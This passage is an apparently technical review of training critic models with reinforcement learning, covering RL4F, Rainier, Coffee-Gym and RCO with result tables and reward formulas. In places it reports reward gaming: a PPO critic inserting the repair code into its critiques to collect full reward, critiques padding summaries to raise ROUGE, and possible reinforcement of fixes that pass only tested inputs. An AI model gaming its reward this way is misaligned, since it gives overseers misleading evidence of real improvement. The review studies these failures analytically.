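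The researchers also had the model that wrote the summary revise it using the critiques, and compared this with direct refinement, in which the model is asked to improve its answer without a critique. This comparison matters because a model may improve its answer on a second try without help. Critiques worked better only when the model wrote several, scored them for helpfulness and used the best. When direct refinement also included a selection step, with the model choosing the best of eight rewrites, it did at least as well and possibly better. Small models gained little or nothing from either method. Saunders and colleagues listed not using reinforcement learning as one of their limitations, and said their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

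A few months later, *Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022) did reward a model for its effect on another model, though the rewarded model didn't write critiques. Rainier reads a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge and writes a background statement, such as "Vinyl is a type of plastic." A second, frozen model reads the statement and picks an answer. Rainier first learned to imitate statements from a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. PPO training then gave it a reward near +1 when its statement changed the second model's answer from wrong to right, and near −1 when it changed the answer from right to wrong.

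On five sets of questions of the kind used in training, the second model averaged 55.1 per cent without statements, 57.0 with statements from the imitation-only Rainier, and 60.4 after PPO. PPO without the imitation stage gave 53.7, worse than using no statements. On four unfamiliar sets, the scores were 39.6 without statements, 40.7 after imitation and 41.5 after PPO, so imitation accounted for more than half of the small gain. After PPO, Rainier beat the larger GPT-3 model it had imitated on the familiar questions, where GPT-3 scored 59.5, but not on the unfamiliar ones, where GPT-3 scored 45.0.

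Chae and colleagues cite Rainier when they argue that raising the probability of reference feedback does little for code editing. Rainier involved neither code nor editing, and its input never included an attempted answer. Imitation also helped in every comparison that Liu and colleagues made. Their results support the narrower claim that rewarding a text for its effect can add to the gains from imitation.

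### How RL4F trains its critic

Akyürek and colleagues trained a critic that takes a task and an attempted answer as input, as the critic in the summary study did. Like Rainier, it is a T5-large, an open Google model, trained first by imitation and then by PPO. The editor is a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002.

For sorting, the supervised stage used 40,000 scripted examples and the PPO stage another 10,000, with 1,000 lists held back for testing. Each list had 3 to 12 words. The planning data came from Interscript, which pairs flawed plans for everyday goals, such as riding a bus, with human critiques. It had only 253 training examples and 169 test examples. The summaries came from Saunders and colleagues' dataset, with 14,230 training examples and 2,658 test examples.

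In each round of PPO, GPT-3 receives a prompt containing worked corrections, followed by the task, the attempted answer and the critic's new critique. It needs the worked corrections because nobody has trained it to follow critiques of this kind. The prompt includes six corrections for sorting, three for planning and only one for summaries, where the passages are long.

For sorting, the reward is an inverse edit distance. With $y'$ for the revised list and $y^*$ for the correct one,

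$$R(y') = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(y', y^*)}{\max(|y'|, |y^*|)}$$

where Lev, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of words that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other, and the bars denote a list's length. Suppose the correct list is book, greek, house, mug. A revision that leaves out "mug" is one insertion away and scores 0.75. A revision that has all four words but swaps "greek" and "house" needs two changes and scores 0.5. Only a perfect list scores 1.

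Plans and summaries have no single correct wording, so their reward is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how much two texts overlap. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. In the planning task, GPT-3 proposes a single edit to the plan, such as inserting "walk to the bus stop" after step 8, and the score depends on the wording of that edit.

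### A quarter of the lists

| What GPT-3 received before revising | Lists exactly right | Average inverse edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (its first answers) | 63.7% | 0.91 |
| A critique from the supervised critic | 38.9% | 0.82 |
| A critique from the critic after PPO | 66.1% | 0.92 |
| The instruction "Improve the answer." | 65.9% | 0.92 |
| A correct critique | 75.9% | 0.94 |

GPT-3 sorted 637 of the 1,000 test lists correctly, but after it revised its answers using the supervised critic's advice, the number of correct lists fell by 248. Under exact match, a list is either right or wrong, so GPT-3 must have made at least 248 correct lists wrong, or 39 per cent of the 637. The figure is higher if the advice also helped it fix some wrong lists.

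In an example from the appendix, GPT-3 sorted twelve words correctly, but the supervised critic's feedback was that "melted" was in the wrong position. GPT-3 then moved it ahead of "juices", which made the list wrong. For the same original list, the feedback from the critic trained with PPO was that the order was correct, and GPT-3 did not change it.

Akyürek and colleagues blame the mismatch between the scripted errors and GPT-3's own. Each scripted list contained at most one error, while GPT-3's answers sometimes contained several. In another printed example, GPT-3 had replaced "unjust" with "injustice" and had also misplaced "boosters" after "businessmen". Both critics pointed out the changed word but not the misplaced one. GPT-3 didn't restore "unjust" after either critique, and even if it had, "boosters" would still have been out of order.

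This mismatch can explain why the supervised critic repaired so few wrong lists, but it does not explain well why the critic made correct lists wrong. A correctly sorted list looks the same however it was produced, and the script had left most of the training lists intact and paired them with the critique "The list is correctly sorted." The critic had therefore trained on thousands of inputs much like the ones it later got wrong.

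A likelier cause, though nobody has tested it, is that the critic was bad at checking alphabetical order and guessed instead. A model trained to imitate critiques will reproduce the mix in its training data if it can't tell good lists from bad ones. If 40 per cent of the training lists contained a planted error, such a critic would also find fault with about 40 per cent of correct lists. The paper gives no exact share, only that most lists were intact, but a false-alarm rate near 40 per cent would explain why the answers got worse. Counting how often the supervised critic approves a correct list would be an easy test, and it wouldn't require running GPT-3 again.

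### What PPO changed

The PPO stage used a different objective from the supervised stage and, it seems, different answers. According to the appendix, the researchers sampled initial answers for sorting from GPT-3 and used the single scripted errors for the supervised stage. They don't explicitly say that the 10,000 PPO training lists came with GPT-3's answers, but that is the natural reading. If so, the second stage gave the critic a new reward, its first practice on real errors and additional training. The rise from 38.9 to 66.1 per cent can't be credited to the reward alone.

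Two more runs would separate the causes. The first is SFT on GPT-3's own answers, with critiques written by a script that compares each answer to the correct order. The second is PPO on the scripted errors. The first run would have been easy, and Saunders and colleagues had already done something similar. For their own alphabetizing task, they sampled answers from the model and used a hand-coded program to write critiques naming a missing word, an extra word or a misordered pair. But they measured whether the resulting model's critiques were valid and didn't report whether revisions improved, so their results can't replace the missing run.

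A critic that approved every list would presumably have left GPT-3 near its original 63.7 per cent, so 24.8 points of the 27-point rise only undid the harm of the supervised stage, and the other 2.4 were an improvement on having no critic. The revision reward is well suited to undoing this kind of harm. When a critic is unsure about a list that is probably correct, a false alarm could spoil a good answer, while approval would leave it unchanged, so PPO should push the critic towards approval. Learning to do this is useful, but it takes much less skill than finding errors.

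Correct critiques would have gained 12.2 points, so the PPO critic achieved about a fifth of what was available.

### The one-line instruction

The most damaging result for RL4F is that GPT-3 reached 65.9 per cent with the instruction "Improve the answer," which contained nothing about the particular list. The PPO critic beat that score by two lists in a thousand, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-3 did have some other guidance, since the worked corrections in its prompt showed that some answers need no repair.

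Akyürek and colleagues concede that direct refinement is competitive on "this simple task" and respond by testing repeated revision. When GPT-3 repeatedly received the same instruction, it sometimes scrambled lists that were already correct and fixed no new ones. Repeated critiques from the PPO critic led to as many as seven more corrections. This is some evidence that the critic had learned something about the lists, but seven corrections would be a gain of less than one percentage point if the test covered all 1,000 lists.

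They also compared RL4F with critiques that GPT-3 wrote for itself, which reduced accuracy to 21.6 per cent, well below even the supervised critic. When text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, wrote both the critiques and the revisions, accuracy was 58.6 per cent. The prompt was partly to blame. It showed the model the proposed order but not the original list, so the model couldn't tell whether a word was missing or invented. One of the prompt's three sample critiques also wrongly said that "whimsical" should come last in a list that included "zestful".

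Still, the scores with poor critiques and with no critique both suggest that a false diagnosis did far more harm than a vague request, because GPT-3 sorted quite well and followed instructions readily. A critic for such an editor must first avoid making good answers worse, and this critic had to learn that before it could help.

Another baseline makes RL4F look better than it should. The researchers fine-tuned davinci, an earlier GPT-3 model, to sort the lists itself, and it got 55.3 per cent right. They present RL4F's higher score as a win for a small critic over full fine-tuning. But code-davinci-002, the model that RL4F advises, scored 63.7 per cent without any advice, so the comparison partly measures the difference between two versions of GPT-3.

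### Plans and summaries

The other two tasks allow a cleaner comparison of the training methods because both datasets already included flawed answers with human critiques, so no script was needed. As far as the paper describes, SFT and PPO used the same kinds of flawed answers. The ROUGE columns below show what PPO maximised, the average of the three scores. BLEURT is a separate, learned measure of similarity in meaning, and it can be negative.

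| Source of critiques | Plans, ROUGE | Plans, BLEURT | Summaries, ROUGE | Summaries, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer." | 10.7 | −1.07 | 50.4 | 0.09 |
| MemPrompt | 11.8 | −1.18 | 44.9 | 0.09 |
| Supervised critic | 12.8 | −1.02 | 50.1 | 0.06 |
| Critic after PPO | 14.8 | −0.92 | 52.0 | 0.10 |
| Human critiques | 28.9 | −0.69 | 54.8 | 0.22 |

MemPrompt, which stores old human critiques and retrieves one written for a similar case, scored best on a few planning measures not shown in the table. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to seven test plans that were near copies of training plans.

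PPO improved on SFT by about two ROUGE points on both summaries and plans, and the supervised critic didn't collapse on either task. On summaries, the supervised critic did about as well as the bare instruction. The paper gives no score for the unrevised summaries, so it's unclear whether any of the critics improved them. On plans, the supervised critic did better than the instruction. Its ROUGE-1 score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and PPO's lead was 2.7, so the planning result probably isn't noise. Still, the gain was modest, the test was small, and human critiques were nearly twice as good.

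Results on these two tasks therefore suggest that a revision reward helps somewhat even when the supervised critic has seen suitable errors. They don't support the idea that imitation usually makes answers worse.

Unlike the supervised critic, the PPO critic trained on the score that appears in the table, so its gain may not mean better answers. For sorting this hardly matters, because the reward reaches its maximum only when the list is exactly right. But a summary can gain ROUGE points by sharing more words with the reference without becoming more accurate. The paper prints three of the PPO critic's summary critiques, and all three ask for more detail. One led GPT-3 to add that a man called Gary "has a son, Steven" to a summary of how he feels about his life.

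The paper's best answer is that two measures outside the reward, BLEURT and BERTScore, also favour PPO over SFT. BERTScore, a learned measure similar to BLEURT, rose from 92.9 to 93.6 on summaries and from 86.99 to 87.23 on plans. Both measures still compare the revision with the same reference text. The tendency towards extra detail may also come from the human critiques, since most critiques from Saunders and colleagues' model pointed out missing content too. Readers comparing the revised summaries would have provided better evidence than any of these scores.

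Akyürek and colleagues also trained critics of three sizes on the planning task, from 60 million to 770 million parameters. Revisions improved considerably as the PPO critic grew, but the supervised critic showed no such trend. With 253 training examples, a larger supervised critic may have had too few critiques to learn from, whereas PPO could keep generating and scoring new critiques of the same plans. The experiment doesn't show how a larger supervised critic would perform with more data.

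### Semantic drift

Training a critic for results does not ensure that it keeps writing good English. If an odd phrase happens to make GPT-3 revise well, PPO will reinforce it. Researchers call the gradual departure from ordinary language or meaning semantic drift. One of the main attractions of written feedback is that a person can read it and judge whether it is right, and semantic drift would remove that.

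Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that they added no explicit safeguard. Their PPO includes the usual KL penalty, but for sorting its coefficient started at only 0.00001. Even if the critic made a critique $e^{20}$ times (roughly half a billion times) as probable as before, the penalty at that setting would be 0.0002, whereas getting one more word right in a twelve-word list is worth 0.08. The settings also specify a target divergence, so the penalty may have grown during training. For plans and summaries, the coefficient started a thousand times higher.

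They respond that they saw little drift. Most critiques remained intelligible, and they speculate that GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish, in which case the reward would discourage drift. They didn't measure the drift, and they call for closer study.

Fluent feedback is also easier to produce than useful feedback. For a plan to turn on a computer, the PPO critic wrote that you have to press the power switch before you can relax. The sentence is clear, but the plan already had the steps in that order, and GPT-3 responded with an incorrect edit.

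RL4F's critic advised only GPT-3, so a habit that worked on GPT-3 alone would have gone unnoticed. Liu and colleagues had used a better check on Rainier. They gave its statements to four question-answering models that had played no part in its training, and all four improved, which makes it unlikely that Rainier had merely found phrases that worked on one model. They also had people read the statements without knowing their effect. The readers rated as helpful 84 per cent of the statements that had corrected an answer, but found a quarter of all the statements they read to be factually wrong.

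## Repairing code in Coffee-Gym: four training methods compared

In the RL4F sorting experiment, the reward and the training lists changed together, so we can't tell which change fixed the critic. Coffee-Gym allows a closer comparison. Chae and colleagues trained a code critic by imitation, then trained copies of it further by rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. PPO produced the most useful critiques. With advice from the PPO critic, an editor with 7 billion parameters repaired 73.8 per cent of the functions in a bug-fixing benchmark, up from 60.4 per cent without advice. That gain is fairly secure, but the ranking of the methods rests on smaller differences, and the case against imitation is weaker than it first appears.

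### Human mistakes and model-written critiques

Coffee, the dataset behind Coffee-Gym, contains 44,782 wrong programs that people submitted to a competitive programming site. Each comes with the correct program that the same person eventually submitted. Moon, Chae and colleagues drew the programs from 742 problems spread evenly over five levels of difficulty for *COFFEE* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group.

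In one problem, the program must print the position at which each letter of the alphabet first appears in a word, or −1 if the letter is absent. The programmer worked out the positions correctly but printed them as a bracketed Python list instead of as separate numbers. The reference critique is that the list is set up correctly but needs unpacking with the `*` operator. Most programs need more repair than this one, with about four faulty lines on average.

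Chae and colleagues wanted human mistakes because they vary more than a model's. When they compared wrong solutions to the same problems, those from ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled one another more than people's did. Using human mistakes avoids one weakness of RL4F, whose script inserted at most one error in each list.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the critiques with the corrected program in view, although the abstract of the published paper calls them human-written. In the 2023 version of the prompt, Moon and colleagues asked for one sentence about the faulty logic and told the model not to mention the correct code, which the critic trained on these critiques will never see. Raters who had passed a Python test scored 100 of the critiques for correctness. The average was 3.88 out of 5, and 31 per cent of the ratings were 3 or lower, so a fair number of the critiques were mediocre.

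Coffee also includes deliberately wrong critiques. To produce them, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo two successive failed attempts by the same programmer and told it to assume that the later one was completely correct. The model then explained how to turn one broken program into another. These critiques are as fluent and specific as correct ones, so neither a critic nor an editor can learn to recognise them by their style. A critique labelled wrong can still be partly right, because the programmer may have fixed one of two bugs between the attempts.

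GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote test inputs for each problem, and the correct program supplied the expected outputs, giving an average of 35.5 tests per problem. Chae and colleagues checked the tests on 200 wrong programs, and none passed every test. With a sample of that size, the true share of wrong programs that would pass every test could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The wrong programs passed 34 per cent of the tests on average, so an editor that returns a program unchanged receives about a third of the maximum reward.

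### An editor that depends on the critique

CoffeeEval, the reward, is the share of tests that the revised program passes. With $k$ tests, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and an expected output $z_i$,

$$\text{CoffeeEval}(q, y, c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y'(x_i) = z_i\,\right], \qquad y' \sim e(\cdot \mid q, y, c)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the revised program $y'$ gives the expected output and 0 if it doesn't.

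This score can separate good critiques from bad ones only if the editor's success depends on the critique, and a strong editor's often doesn't. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time after correct critiques and 51.8 per cent after wrong ones. A developer would need about 14,000 revisions after each kind of critique for a difference this small to be twice its standard error, so a critic trained on such a reward would be learning almost entirely from noise.

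Chae and colleagues therefore trained an editor, starting from DeepSeek-Coder, to act on whatever advice it receives. The target text was the programmer's correct program after a correct critique, and the programmer's next failed attempt after a wrong one. In the first round of training, they put the word "Correct" or "Wrong" before each target program to keep the model from confusing the two. A second round used the same data without these labels.

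The trained editor succeeded 52.0 per cent of the time after correct critiques and 28.4 per cent after wrong ones, compared with 36.0 and about 29 per cent before training. Nearly all the improvement came from better use of correct critiques, while wrong ones did about as much damage as before. The developer's check would now take 33 revisions of each kind instead of 14,000.

CoffeeEval remains a rough measure of any single critique. Its scores have a correlation of only 0.149 with the labels "correct" and "wrong", so they account for about 2 per cent of the variation in the labels. That was still the best result in the comparison, higher than the same method with untrained editors and higher than GPT-4-Turbo rating each critique directly on a scale from 1 to 5. Oddly, the pass rates give a higher correlation. If the test set has equal numbers of correct and wrong critiques, rates of 52.0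 and 28.4 per cent give a correlation of 0.24 between passing every test and having had a correct critique. Partial scores may explain the lower figure, since a program that is still broken can pass many of its tests.

A weak correlation matters less for training than it would for grading individual critiques. Some of the disagreement comes from the loose labels. A policy gradient also averages over many samples, so random errors in the reward tend to cancel, though consistent errors don't. In an appendix, Chae and colleagues note that their PPO critic sometimes put the code for the repair into its critique. Such a critique gets the full reward if the code is right, even though the critic has solved the problem itself and the editor only has to copy the answer.

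### What the PPO critic added

The main results are for DeepSeek-Coder without the special training. The researchers tested it on the 164 Python functions in HumanEvalFix and on 180 wrong programs from Coffee, written for problems that were not in the training data.

| What DeepSeek-Coder received | HumanEvalFix | Coffee test |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong program only | 60.4% | 33.8% |
| The wrong program and a critique from the PPO critic | 73.8% | 47.2% |

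With critiques, DeepSeek-Coder gained 13.4 points on both tests, repairing 22 more functions on HumanEvalFix and 24 more programs on the Coffee test. If we treat the scores with and without critiques as independent samples, each gain has a standard error of about 5.1 points. Each gain is therefore 2.6 standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 3 to 23 points. Both conditions used the same programs, which usually makes the true standard error smaller, but calculating it requires knowing which programs were repaired only with critiques and which only without. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the critic helped DeepSeek-Coder, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

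Chae and colleagues also tried the critic with other open editors and compared it with other sources of feedback. Error messages and other results from running the code, which need no critic, improved every editor. Critiques that the open models wrote for themselves were much less reliable. Overall, the PPO critic did better than these alternatives and about as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Matching GPT-3.5-Turbo is notable because that model wrote the references from which the critic first learned. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo could see the answer when it wrote those references, but not when it served as a rival critic.

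The benefit was largest where the code lacked a step or called the wrong function, faults that take some explaining. It was small on unfamiliar material. On problems about NumPy, a library for numerical computing, the critic raised another editor's score from 68.3 to 70.3 per cent.

### The order of the methods

All further training started from the same supervised critic. This critic also generated the ten critiques per program used for rejection sampling and for one version of DPO. Two other versions of DPO used preference pairs from other sources.

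| Method | Critiques that training favours | Did the editor choose them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | New ones with high CoffeeEval scores | Yes | Best |
| DPO, best against worst | The best of ten over the worst of ten | Yes | Best of the DPO versions |
| DPO, correct against wrong | Coffee's correct critique over its wrong one | No | Close behind |
| DPO, teacher against student | GPT-3.5-Turbo's critique over the supervised critic's own | No | Far behind |
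| Rejection sampling | The best of ten | Yes | Behind PPO and best-against-worst DPO |

Chae and colleagues suspect that the teacher-against-student pairs failed because the teacher's critique was not always the better one. The most consistent difference between the two critiques in each pair is also who wrote them, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the critic write more like GPT-3.5-Turbo, which it has already learned to imitate. This version of DPO is therefore closer to additional imitation training than to training on results.

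The correct-against-wrong pairs avoid this problem because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote both critiques in each pair. The two critiques differ mainly in the repair they recommend. Although these pairs were made without running an editor, the critic trained on them was nearly as good as the one trained on CoffeeEval scores. Much of DPO's gain may therefore have come from contrasting right and wrong diagnoses rather than from measuring what the editor did with them.

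PPO's lead has at least two possible causes. Chae and colleagues suggest that PPO does better because its critiques stay current as the critic changes, while DPO learns from a fixed starting model. But PPO also scores new critiques for every batch, while the other methods used one set of ten per program, so PPO may have done better because it had more evidence to learn from. Running DPO for several rounds, with fresh pairs each time and the same total number of revisions as PPO, would distinguish between the two explanations.

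The order of the methods is also uncertain. On a test the size of HumanEvalFix, with pass rates near 70 per cent, the difference between two critics has a standard error of about 5 points. Two methods would have to differ by around 10 points to be clearly distinguishable, or somewhat less if they were compared function by function. The best critic scored 13.4 points above no critique. PPO can plausibly be separated from the weakest methods, but the order of those in the middle could change with a different set of 164 functions or another training run.

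A second experiment gives the ranking some support. A model called OpenCodeInterpreter wrote programs for HumanEval, the benchmark from which HumanEvalFix derives, and revised them over five rounds with advice from each critic. The experiment is valuable mainly because the model was repairing its own bugs. Scores rose over the rounds, and the PPO and DPO critics helped more than the rejection-sampling one. All the scores lay between 78 and 84 per cent, a range of about ten functions.

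Judging by the examples that Chae and colleagues print, the PPO critic comments only on the faulty part of the code, while the supervised critic adds irrelevant suggestions. A reward based on the editor's revisions would encourage this focus, since each irrelevant suggestion gives the editor another chance to break something. In a separate study, three raters scored critiques of 100 programs from the Coffee test and found the PPO critic's more accurate and helpful than those of the rival models.

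### How much imitation achieved

Chae and colleagues claim that imitation achieves little, and their opening chart shows a supervised critic at 64.6 per cent and the PPO critic at 73.8. The 9.2-point gap appears to support the claim, but it combines the effects of training method and data, because the supervised critic learned from a different dataset, Code-Feedback, in which GPT-4 commented on programs written by models.

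The supervised critic trained on Coffee is the fair baseline, because all the other methods started from it. It gave more helpful feedback than the critic trained on Code-Feedback, so part of the gap in the opening chart is due to the training data. Even 64.6 per cent is seven functions more than DeepSeek-Coder repaired on its own.

The strongest evidence against imitation comes from the 2023 paper. Moon and colleagues trained both the critic and the editor on Coffee, using Code Llama, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They also trained a selector, a model that reads several critiques and picks the one most likely to help. The scores are for HumanEvalFix.

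| What the editor received | Functions repaired |
|---|---|
| A critique of some other program | 25.6% |
| A critique from the supervised critic | 38.4% |
| No critique | 42.6% |
| The selector's choice from the supervised critic | 45.1% |
| A critique from the critic after DPO | 45.9% |
| The selector's choice from the critic after DPO | 51.2% |
| A critique from GPT-4 | 61.7% |
| The supervised critic's best critique, chosen by running the tests | 66.4% |

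The supervised critic made the editor worse, as in RL4F, though only by seven functions, less than one standard error. DPO improved on it by 7.5 points, about 1.4 standard errors. Only the full system, with DPO and the selector, is clearly better than the supervised critic. On Coffee's own test programs, however, Moon and colleagues report that the supervised critic also failed to improve the editor, and on the *Coffee* project page they describe the result as worse than editing without feedback.

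Judging by human ratings, the reason is that the supervised critic was fairly good at proposing repairs but poor at finding the errors that mattered. One would expect this weakness from training on references written with hindsight.

The editor also affected the results. Given a critique of an unrelated program, it repaired 25.6 per cent of the functions, compared with 42.6 per cent with no critique, a fall of 17 points, or more than three standard errors. Moon and colleagues had trained this editor only on correct critiques, so its training gave it no examples of wrong critiques to ignore. An editor that follows critiques closely is useful to a developer for computing a reward, because it exposes bad critiques, but it is a problem for a user whose critic is often wrong. The same supervised critic could therefore look harmful with this editor and harmless with GPT-4-Turbo, whose repairs are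 hardly affected by wrong critiques.

The last row of the table is the most favourable to imitation. When the researchers sampled several critiques from the supervised critic and used the tests to choose among them, the editor repaired 66.4 per cent of the functions, more than it did with GPT-4's critiques. Choosing at random from the same samples gave 39.6 per cent. Some of this difference is luck, since an editor that makes several attempts will sometimes succeed whatever the critique. Still, the supervised critic seems to have been able to write a useful critique for many more programs than its single attempts suggest, but it had no way to pick out the useful one. Training on results can supply this ability, and it needs a supervised critic of this kind to start from.

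Moon and colleagues also ran a control that few other studies include, in which they applied DPO to the editor instead of the critic and gave it no critiques. The editor repaired 45.7 per cent of the functions, compared with 45.9 per cent with the DPO critic's help. A developer who could train the editor would therefore have gained almost nothing from the critic until the selector was added.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a newer study, reports more favorable results for imitation. It tests small critics for coding agents, which work on whole software projects by issuing up to 150 commands in a row. The benchmark is SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source software. For all six agents, a critic trained only by SFT led to more solved problems than either an untrained critic or no critic. DPO on pairs of critiques then improved the result for all six, and the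 final gains over no critic ranged from 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The six results are not independent, because the agents attempted the same problems, but their agreement is hard to reconcile with a general claim that imitation achieves little. The consistent gains from DPO do support the other half of the argument, that training on preferences helps.

### Wrong programs only

Like HumanEvalFix, Coffee contains only wrong programs, so the critics were neither trained nor tested on telling correct programs from wrong ones. A developer using such a critic would first need another way to find the broken programs. For programs written by ChatGPT, Moon and colleagues ran example tests and gave the critic only the programs that failed.

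The results on those programs were much weaker than on planted bugs. The full system repaired 51.2 per cent of the functions in HumanEvalFix, but only 22.8 per cent of ChatGPT's failures on HumanEval and 7.5 per cent of those on MBPP, a set of beginners' problems. On APPS, which includes problems from job interviews and competitions, it repaired between 0.7 and 1.7 per cent, depending on the difficulty. The rates are lower partly because the problems ChatGPT fails are the hard ones. But those are also the problems for which people want a critic, so a benchmark of small planted bugs overstates how much one would help.

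Chae and colleagues list several other limits. They trained critics of only one size, from one model family, on one programming language. They tested whether programs work, not whether they are fast or readable. And because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the test inputs, a program that mishandles some unusual input could pass every test. This last risk grows with training. The 200 wrong programs used to check the tests came from people who had never seen those tests, whereas PPO rewards critiques that lead to passing programs throughout training, so it would reinforce a critique that fixed only the tested inputs.

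### The same four methods on editors

In September 2026, a team in Singapore compared similar methods for training code editors instead of critics (Zhu, Lim and Kan, *When Models Edit Too Much*). They were concerned that models often fix a bug by rewriting correct code. In their main example, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line error by deleting five lines and inserting 60.

They planted bugs in working programs with a script, so the smallest possible repair was always known. SFT trained a model with 4 billion parameters on those smallest repairs. For the next two methods, the model wrote eight repairs of each program. Rejection sampling kept the three smallest that passed the tests, and DPO preferred the smallest to the largest. Reinforcement learning, of the GRPO type, sampled 16 repairs and gave each a reward of

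$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - (\text{excess edit}) & \text{if the program passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The excess edit is the size of the model's change minus the size of the smallest repair. Both sizes are edit distances in code tokens, divided by the program's length. A working program with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a broken one. The researchers tested each editor on 400 programs with the kinds of bugs used in training, and on 400 with 20 other kinds. They also measured how much each method changed the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming.

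| Method | Familiar bugs repaired | New kinds of bug repaired | Excess edit on new kinds | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The methods rank in the same order in the last two columns as in Coffee-Gym. Of the three methods that still worked on new bugs, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits and did the least damage to general skill, followed by DPO and then rejection sampling. However, all three repaired about the same share of bugs. They differ by less than one percentage point, and the standard error of each difference is about three points.

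The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of bugs. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with exactly one bug in every program, rejection sampling repaired 75.8 per cent of the new kinds of bug and reinforcement learning 75.3, while DPO fell to 64.0. The untrained model had repaired 74.5 per cent. None of the methods made the model appreciably better at fixing bugs. Reinforcement learning taught it to make smaller edits, as it also did on real bugs in Java programs, where the pass rate stayed about the same.

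Extra sampling doesn't explain the smaller edits. With 8 samples per program, the same as the other methods, reinforcement learning still repaired 76.3 per cent of new kinds of bug with an excess of only 0.030. Chae and his co-authors did not run this check on PPO.

SFT's collapse on new bugs is the most striking result in the table. The model had learned to undo the kinds of damage the script introduced and could repair little else. It might have done better with less training, since Zhu and colleagues did not search widely for the best settings. But rejection sampling held up on new bugs after the same three epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate, and it too trains by raising the probability of fixed target texts. The main difference is that its targets were repairs the model had written itself. So, at least for editors, the problem with imitation may lie less in the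 loss function than in who wrote the texts the model imitates.

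## Preferring better critiques or preferring better revisions

DPO learns from pairs of critiques in which one is labeled as better. A judge can choose the better one by comparing the critiques themselves or only the revisions they led to. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of label on five small open critics. The critics trained on judgments of revisions were much more useful than those trained on judgments of critiques, which often helped no more than a bare request to revise. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the labels, because the two sets of critics also trained with different losses and on different data.

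### What the judge compares

The method of Yu and colleagues, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), brings the revision reward to tasks that no test can score, such as dialogue and summaries, as well as to questions, mathematics and code. For each first answer the critic writes four critiques, and the model that wrote the answer revises it five times after each one. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every revision with the first answer. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because language models often favour an answer for its position. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the first answer. A critique's utility is the average over its $M = 5$ revisions and both orders:

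$$\text{CU}(c_i) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(s_{ij} + s'_{ij}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ and $s'_{ij}$ are the scores of revision $j$ in the two orders. Training one critic on 8,000 answers takes 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgments.

For the comparison, the same judge chose between pairs of critiques directly, and the critics were trained on those choices with DPO. The editor was not used to produce these labels.

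Critique utility measures improvement over the first answer, so it includes improvements the editor would have made without a critique. When editors revised with no critique, the test judge preferred the revision 72.6 per cent of the time, so even an empty critique can have a high utility. This does little harm in training, because it raises the utility of all four critiques of an answer by the same amount. But a test score of 75 is only slightly better than the score for revising with no critique.

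### One objective and two losses

RCO and DPO both start from the objective behind PPO's KL penalty. For a single first answer, let $r(c)$ be the reward of critique $c$, and look for the distribution $p$ over critiques that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[r(c)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is the starting model with each critique reweighted by its reward:

$$p^*(c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(c)/\beta}\right]$$

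To check this, solve the first equation for $r(c)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best choice. Rearranged, the same equation says

$$\frac{r(c)}{\beta} = \log\frac{p^*(c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \log Z$$

Calculating $Z$ exactly would require a sum over every possible critique. DPO avoids this sum by using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice which assumes that a judge prefers $c^+$ to $c^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(c^+) - r(c^-))$. Both critiques have the same $Z$, so it cancels in the difference. Replacing $p^*$ with the critic being trained and maximising the likelihood of the judge's choices then gives the DPO loss.

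RCO keeps $Z$ and estimates it from the $N = 4$ sampled critiques, using critique utility as the reward. For each critique, $g_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the equation, and training minimises the squared gaps:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\text{CU}(c_i)/\beta}, \qquad g_i = \frac{\text{CU}(c_i)}{\beta} - \log\hat{Z} - \log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c_i)}, \qquad L_{\text{RCO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_1^2 + \dots + g_N^2}{2N}\right]$$

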